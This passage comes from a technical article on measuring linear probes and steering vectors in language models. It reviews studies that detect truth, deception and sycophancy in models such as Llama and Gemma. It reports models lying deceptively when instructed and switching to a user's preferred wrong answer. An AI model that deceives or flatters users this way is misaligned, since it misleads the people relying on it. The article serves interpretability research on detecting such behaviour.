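| Best separator, (1, −0.909) | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.989 |

The new measure ranks the directions in the same order as AUC and puts the timestamp's true effect last. This happens because, in the closed form, c rises with s for any given target. The direction that separates best therefore scores highest, even when the purpose is to remove the timestamp.

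Using the paired difference as the reference wouldn't solve the problem. In the formula, it would have to serve as a detector, and its scores depend on units. R² also drops to 0.79 when the reference is a difference of means, the closest thing to a paired difference in these experiments, so it is a worse reference for predicting AUC. If we instead whiten the activations and compare the weights with δ in the whitened space, the cosine is s/s_max, which is again a measure of separability.

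Weighting by Σ⁻¹ instead of Σₓ gives a cosine between two displacements that doesn't depend on units. In the example with the correlated feature, the difference of means (1, 0.6) then has a cosine of 0.96 with the true effect, compared with 0.86 for the ordinary cosine in the original units. The score is higher because the error lies along the noisier neuron. It may be too high, since the rest of the network can respond strongly to a noisy neuron. Σ⁻¹ is also hard to estimate when there are more neurons than examples.

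## How well do the two scores work on language models?

Researchers can make pairs for a language model by writing two versions of a text, one with the concept and one without. AUC works as it does for images. Cosine alignment is harder to apply because two sentences that differ in truth also differ in wording, so the paired difference contains the effects of both.

### Making pairs from text

The simplest pairs are true and false versions of a claim. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write hundreds of true claims and then make them false in three ways. The model added "not" ("Peter Pan cannot fly"), changed a quantity ("Humans have 24 pairs of chromosomes") or substituted wrong information ("Berlin is the capital of France").

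Each of these edits changes more than the truth of the claim. Adding a word moves every later word one place along. Replacing Paris with Berlin changes the city and makes the sentence less plausible, because "Paris is the capital of France" appears many times in language models' training data. Averaging over many pairs removes the effects of particular cities but not the effect of plausibility, because nearly all the false versions are less plausible than the true ones.

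Mixing the three edits reduces the influence of any one of them. Suppose the word "not" shifts activations as far as falsity does, but in a perpendicular direction. If every false version contained "not", the cosine between the difference of means and the effect of falsity would be 0.71. If only a third of them did, it would be 1/√(1 + (1/3)²) ≈ 0.95. Mixing edits doesn't help separate falsity from implausibility. For that, researchers would need surprising truths and familiar falsehoods.

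Another approach is to keep the words identical and change the context. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, start with 306 true facts. For each fact, they tell the model that it is an honest assistant in one version and a deceptive one in the other, then make it begin stating the fact in both. They cut off the last five words so that the sentence could still end truthfully or falsely, and record activations only on the words that remain. These words are the same in both versions, but the difference in activations may represent the instruction to be deceptive rather than deception itself.

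Sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user against the evidence, shows how removing one unwanted difference can introduce another:

| Source | Same in both texts | Differs besides sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Bajwa and Poesio | The user's false claim | Whether the reply agrees with the user, and usually its last word |
| Ying and colleagues | The question, the user's biography, and the fact that the model agrees | Which answer the user prefers and the model gives |

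In the first design, a probe could detect agreement instead of sycophancy. To discourage this, Bajwa and Poesio include cases where the user is right and the model agrees, which make up 29% of their non-sycophantic training examples. A probe that detected only agreement would still reach an AUC of 0.71 + 0.29/2 ≈ 0.86, because it would rank sycophantic examples above the 71% of non-sycophantic ones where the model disagrees and tie them with the other 29%. Their five probes scored 0.93 to 0.98 on held-out examples from the same domains, so the probes must have used something more than agreement. On arithmetic, a new domain, the probes scored 0.80 to 0.88, which agreement alone could explain if the share of honest agreements is similar there. Bajwa and Poesio acknowledge that they didn't test for this shortcut.

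The position of the recorded token matters too. A language model processes text from left to right, so an edit affects only the activations from that point on. If two replies differ only in their last word, averaging over all the tokens mixes the one informative activation with many identical ones. This is probably why probes that used only the last token did well on sycophancy. On conversations about high-stakes situations, where the evidence is spread through the text, they did worst.

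*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* gives one reason why vectors for the same behaviour can have a low cosine when they come from different prompts. Some vectors are read at the token just before the answer, where the model has to choose an answer, and others at the answer token, where it has to continue after one. These tasks require different computations. Vectors read at the answer token from nearly identical prompts had cosines of 0.61 to 0.86 with each other.

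### One direction for truth, or several

A timestamp looks much the same in every photograph, but people can say false things for different reasons. Ying and colleagues tested whether one direction covers them all. Their datasets contain five kinds of claim:

- Definitional claims, such as that a triangle has three sides.
- Empirical claims, such as that Paris is the capital of France.
- Logical claims, such as that 99 is less than 100.
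- Fictional claims, such as that Peter Pan can fly.
- Ethical judgements, in which the model calls a described action wrong or not wrong.

The first four kinds have about 1,200 examples each, half of them true, and the ethical set has 4,000.

They added two kinds of lying. For sycophantic lying, they first asked the model science and mathematics questions to get its own answers, then asked again with a message from a supposed expert who preferred a different answer. They kept the cases where the model switched, which Llama-3.3-70B did 8.5% of the time. For expectation-inverted lying, they told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. A true statement then violates the user's expectation, so they labelled true statements as lies and false ones as honest.

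Logistic regression probes trained on the model's activations, averaged over the tokens of its response, reached an AUC above 0.95 on held-out examples within each domain. Probes trained on any one of the five kinds of claim also worked well on the other four, but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying.

In the other direction, the probe trained on expectation-inverted lies had an AUC of about 0.28 on ordinary claims. An AUC this far below 0.5 means that the probe tends to rank the examples in the wrong order. It does so partly because its training labels led it to classify true statements as lies. With the opposite labels, the same method would have given an AUC of about 0.72.

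The score of 0.55 is harder to explain by labels alone. The ordinary probes would have scored near 0 on the inverted set if they detected literal truth regardless of the instructions, and near 1 if they detected whether the model was meeting the user's expectations. The instruction to be dishonest apparently changes how the model represents the statements, so the ordinary direction no longer separates them by either property.

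The training that turns a base model into a chat assistant seems to increase the gap between sycophancy and other falsehoods. Probes trained on ordinary claims scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. In two Qwen models, the gap appeared only with a stronger penalty on the probe's weights, so it depends partly on how researchers train the probe.

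A low cosine between two probes was a poor sign that the probes had learned different concepts. Most pairs of truth probes had an ordinary cosine near zero, including pairs that transferred well. For example, the definitional probe scored 0.99 on empirical claims. The covariance-weighted cosine did distinguish the pairs that transferred from those that didn't.

### A direction that separates everything

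When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the domains, it did about as well on each as the best probe for that domain. They conclude that a general truth direction exists, even though probes trained on a single domain often miss it. They also find directions that work in only one or a few domains, and call this range a "truthfulness spectrum".

To find the two ends of the range, they repeatedly train a probe and remove what it detects. If v is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, each activation a becomes

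$$a' = a - (a\cdot v)\,v$$

which has no component along v. The next probe must use a different direction. They first do this with all domains together, which gives the general directions. The first of these had an accuracy between 0.85 and 1.00 in every domain. They then remove directions shared by groups of domains, and finally train probes on one domain at a time. These last probes were accurate in their own domain and close to chance in the others.

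A general probe can separate every domain even if the domains have nothing in common. Suppose ordinary falsehoods, sycophantic lies and expectation-inverted lies shift activations by the perpendicular unit vectors t, s and e. Let the direction be their sum:

$$w = t + s + e, \qquad w\cdot t = w\cdot s = w\cdot e = 1$$

Each kind of lie raises the score by 1, so w detects all three. If noise is equal in all directions, w's signal-to-noise ratio is √3 times smaller than that of a direction dedicated to one kind of lie, because w has length √3. If the dedicated direction has a ratio of 10, w has a ratio of 5.8 and an AUC above 0.9999. But w's cosine with each of the three shifts is 1/√3 ≈ 0.58. A high AUC in every domain therefore doesn't show whether a direction is a shared truth direction or a sum of unrelated ones.

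Steering can help test whether the model uses one shared direction for truth. If it does, steering along that direction should affect ordinary factual answers directly. A step of length 1 along w moves an activation 0.58 units along the direction for ordinary falsehoods and 0.82 units in directions unrelated to them.

Ying and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 factual questions. For each question, they paired the correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured

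$$\log P(\text{correct answer}) - \log P(\text{wrong answer})$$

before and after adding a direction to the activations. The domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. The best detector across domains was therefore worse for steering than directions that worked in only one. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a combination of specific ones, and that only the specific ones affect the model's output.

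The effects are small. An increase of 0.05 raises the ratio of the two probabilities by about 5%. The specific directions mostly helped when the model already gave the correct answer the higher probability, so they increased its confidence but corrected few mistakes.

The test also favours some directions, because all its questions are factual and most of the specific directions come from factual datasets. The direction learned from sycophancy did more harm than the general one, but the ranking might differ on a test in which users push the model towards wrong answers. Both kinds of direction are also probe weights, so neither is necessarily a good estimate of how activations shift when a statement becomes false.

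### What predicts successful steering

Language-model researchers often compute the difference of means from complete pairs, so its cosine with the average paired difference is 1 by construction. Steering is a separate test because its outcome depends on what the model does next.

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* applied this test to the 36 multiple-choice datasets described earlier, again with Llama 2-7B-Chat. For each one, the researchers added the difference of means to the activations at one layer and tested the model on 500 new questions. Their measure of success was the change in

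$$m = \text{logit}(\text{matching answer}) - \text{logit}(\text{other answer})$$

where a logit is the model's raw score for an answer before it turns the scores into probabilities. If m rises, steering has made the behaviour more likely.

On average it rose, but it fell for about a third of the questions. The share of questions where it fell ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. Agreement among the paired differences and separation along the difference of means both predicted success.

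These two predictors overlap. If every paired difference has length L and the differences have an average cosine of R with their mean direction, the two group means are RL apart. More disagreement among the pairs therefore brings the means closer together, which lowers the separation unless the spread also shrinks. This makes it hard to tell from a correlation across 36 datasets which predictor matters more.

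Disagreement also shortens the steering vector, since its length is RL. Most of the experiments added the vector at its natural length, so behaviours with inconsistent pairs got a weaker push. Braun found that the paired differences were also longer for behaviours that were easier to steer. Vector length may therefore explain some of the variation in effect size. It has less effect on the share of questions that moved the wrong way, because a longer vector in the same direction will often change m in the same direction.

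Braun also measured separation along the directions found by logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis. In one example of a behaviour that was hard to steer, the two groups overlapped along the difference of means, overlapped only slightly along the logistic regression direction, and separated completely along the discriminant direction. The classifiers may have found a concept that the difference of means missed, but this result is weak evidence for that, because Braun measured separation on the same 1,000 activations used to train the classifiers. Each activation in this model has 4,096 entries, so a linear classifier could separate almost any 1,000 of them, whatever their labels.

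Separation along the classifier directions was still numerically lower for the hard behaviours, but the ranking of the behaviours depended on the direction. Separation along the difference of means correlated significantly with separation along the logistic regression direction, but not with separation along the discriminant direction. Researchers who want to predict how well steering will work should measure separation along the vector they will steer with, preferably on new examples.

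Braun's plots also show that adding the steering vector moves the negative activations onto the positive ones, even along the classifier directions. For the averages, this must happen, because

$$h\cdot\bigl(\mu^- + (\mu^+-\mu^-)\bigr) = h\cdot\mu^+$$

for any direction h. The vector can therefore move the average activation to exactly the right place and still change many answers the wrong way.

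Vectors recorded just before the answer were no more reliable. Between 29% and 43% of questions moved the wrong way, depending on the type of training prompt. This is some evidence against token position as the reason, even though the original training activations come from an answer already in the prompt and the test questions have no answer yet.

The examples used to define a behaviour may matter more than the wording of the prompts. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and Lynch (2024) found that the success of steering depended more on the dataset than on the model. For some concepts, spurious biases contributed substantially to the effect. Some vectors that worked on the original prompts failed after reasonable changes to the wording.

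### Scoring detection and steering separately

Multiple-choice questions test whether a vector changes the next token, but not whether the model can still write a sensible answer. *AXBENCH* scores detection and open-ended steering separately. It uses 500 concepts, which can be as specific as the Golden Gate Bridge, at each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

Each method gets 144 training examples per concept. GPT-4o-mini writes the positive examples, which answer ordinary instructions and include the concept. The Gemma model itself writes the negative examples, which are answers without the concept. Because different models write the two groups, a direction could separate them by writing style rather than by the concept.

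The detection test partly guards against directions that capture only GPT-4o-mini's style. It includes harder negatives, which GPT-4o-mini also writes, using a word related to the concept in a different sense. A direction that captured only style couldn't tell these from the positives. The test scores each text by its highest-scoring token, so the concept needs to appear only once.

For steering, the model answers ten new instructions while the method changes its activations. A second language model then gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for the presence of the concept (c), relevance to the instruction (r) and fluency (f). The overall score is their harmonic mean:

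$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/r + 1/f}$$

An answer that scores 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5 overall, and an answer with a zero on any of the three gets 0. A vector that makes the model repeat "Golden Gate Bridge" endlessly therefore fails, even though the concept is present. The strength of the vector also affects the result, so the benchmark picks the best strength on half of the instructions and scores the method on the other half.

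The difference of means was among the best methods for detection. For steering, asking the model to include the concept worked best, followed by fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights. Classifiers did worse at detection, relative to other methods, than they did on image networks. Small training sets and the harder negatives in the test may explain this, since a classifier can depend on details that don't carry over.

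The benchmark's own method, ReFT-r1, trains a single vector for both detection and steering. It uses the vector's dot product with the activations as the detection score, and adds the vector to the activations to steer the model. ReFT-r1 was competitive on both tests, so one vector can be a reasonable compromise even when the best vector for each task would be different.

Sparse autoencoders did poorly on both. These networks are trained without concept labels to describe each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) found in *Steering LLMs?* that sparse autoencoders could steer nearly as well as the benchmark's fine-tuning reference if labelled examples guided the choice of feature. Part of the earlier failure therefore came from how the features were picked and labelled.

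### Is the best detector also the best steerer?

Bajwa and Poesio compared detection and steering for deception, awareness of high stakes and sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B. They used five probes. Four used either the difference of means or logistic regression, with activations from the last token or averaged over all tokens. The fifth used logistic regression and learned how much weight to give each token. They steered with all the resulting directions except the two that used only the last token.

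To measure steering, they showed the model a transcript without the behaviour and asked whether the behaviour was present. With p for the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no", the effect of steering is

$$\frac{p_{\text{steered}} - p_{\text{without}}}{p_{\text{with}} - p_{\text{without}}}$$

where "with" and "without" refer to unsteered transcripts that do and don't show the behaviour. A value of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that steering closed the whole gap. These are the results on new kinds of text, with the AUC first and the steering effect at the standard strength second:

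| Test set | Difference of means, all tokens | Logistic regression, all tokens | Logistic regression, learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception, role-play | 0.654 / 0.13 | 0.706 / −0.02 | 0.657 / 0.09 |
| Deception, same answer in both versions | 0.992 / 0.00 | 0.974 / −0.05 | 0.989 / 0.00 |
| High stakes, real conversations | 0.737 / 0.72 | 0.774 / 0.12 | 0.755 / 0.25 |
| Sycophancy, arithmetic | 0.802 / −0.92 | 0.825 / 0.02 | 0.861 / 0.54 |

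For both high stakes and deception in the role-play examples, logistic regression was best at detection and the difference of means was best at steering. In the other deception test, as in the training pairs, the answers are identical and only the background information makes one of them a lie. The difference of means had the highest AUC on that test, but the margin was small and no direction had much effect on the model. Bajwa and Poesio's overall finding that logistic regression detects deception best comes from combining the two test sets, and 93% of the combined examples are role-play.

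For sycophancy, the difference of means at the last token was the best detector overall, with an AUC of 0.879. Bajwa and Poesio didn't steer with it, so nobody knows whether it would also have steered best. Of the three directions they did steer with, the one that detected sycophancy best had the largest positive effect.

The way they set the steering strength may favour the difference of means. They scale each direction so that one step moves the average activation without the behaviour onto the average activation with it. Only a multiple of the difference of means d can do this exactly. For another direction h, a step can match only the average score along h, and its length is then

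$$\lVert d\rVert\cos\theta$$

where θ is the angle between h and d. A direction with a cosine of 0.3 would get a step only 30% as long. Some of logistic regression's weak effect could therefore come from smaller steps. Sadeghi and Becker's comparison is fairer in this respect, because they allowed every direction the same amount of disturbance to unrelated text.

The results also compare learning methods more than individual vectors, because Bajwa and Poesio learned a new direction at each layer and used different layers for detection and steering. They detected high stakes at layer 20 and sycophancy at layer 19, and steered both at layers 6 to 10. They chose these layers by how well the difference of means performed, which may give that method another advantage. They also computed cosines between the five directions for each behaviour, but these measure how similar the directions are to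 each other, not how well any of them matches a separate ground truth.

The results change again when the test is what the model writes. Bajwa and Poesio had another language model rate how strongly the steered replies showed the behaviour, on a scale from 1 to 10. On the real conversations about high stakes, the difference of means closed 72% of the gap in the model's yes-or-no judgements, but the rating of its replies rose only from 1.67 to 1.92. On arithmetic, the same method moved the judgements in the wrong direction, yet the rating for sycophancy rose from 1.04 to 9.42. The replies also became less coherent, with their rating on a second 10-point scale falling from 8.17 to 4.17. With a step twice as long, both ratings fell to 1.
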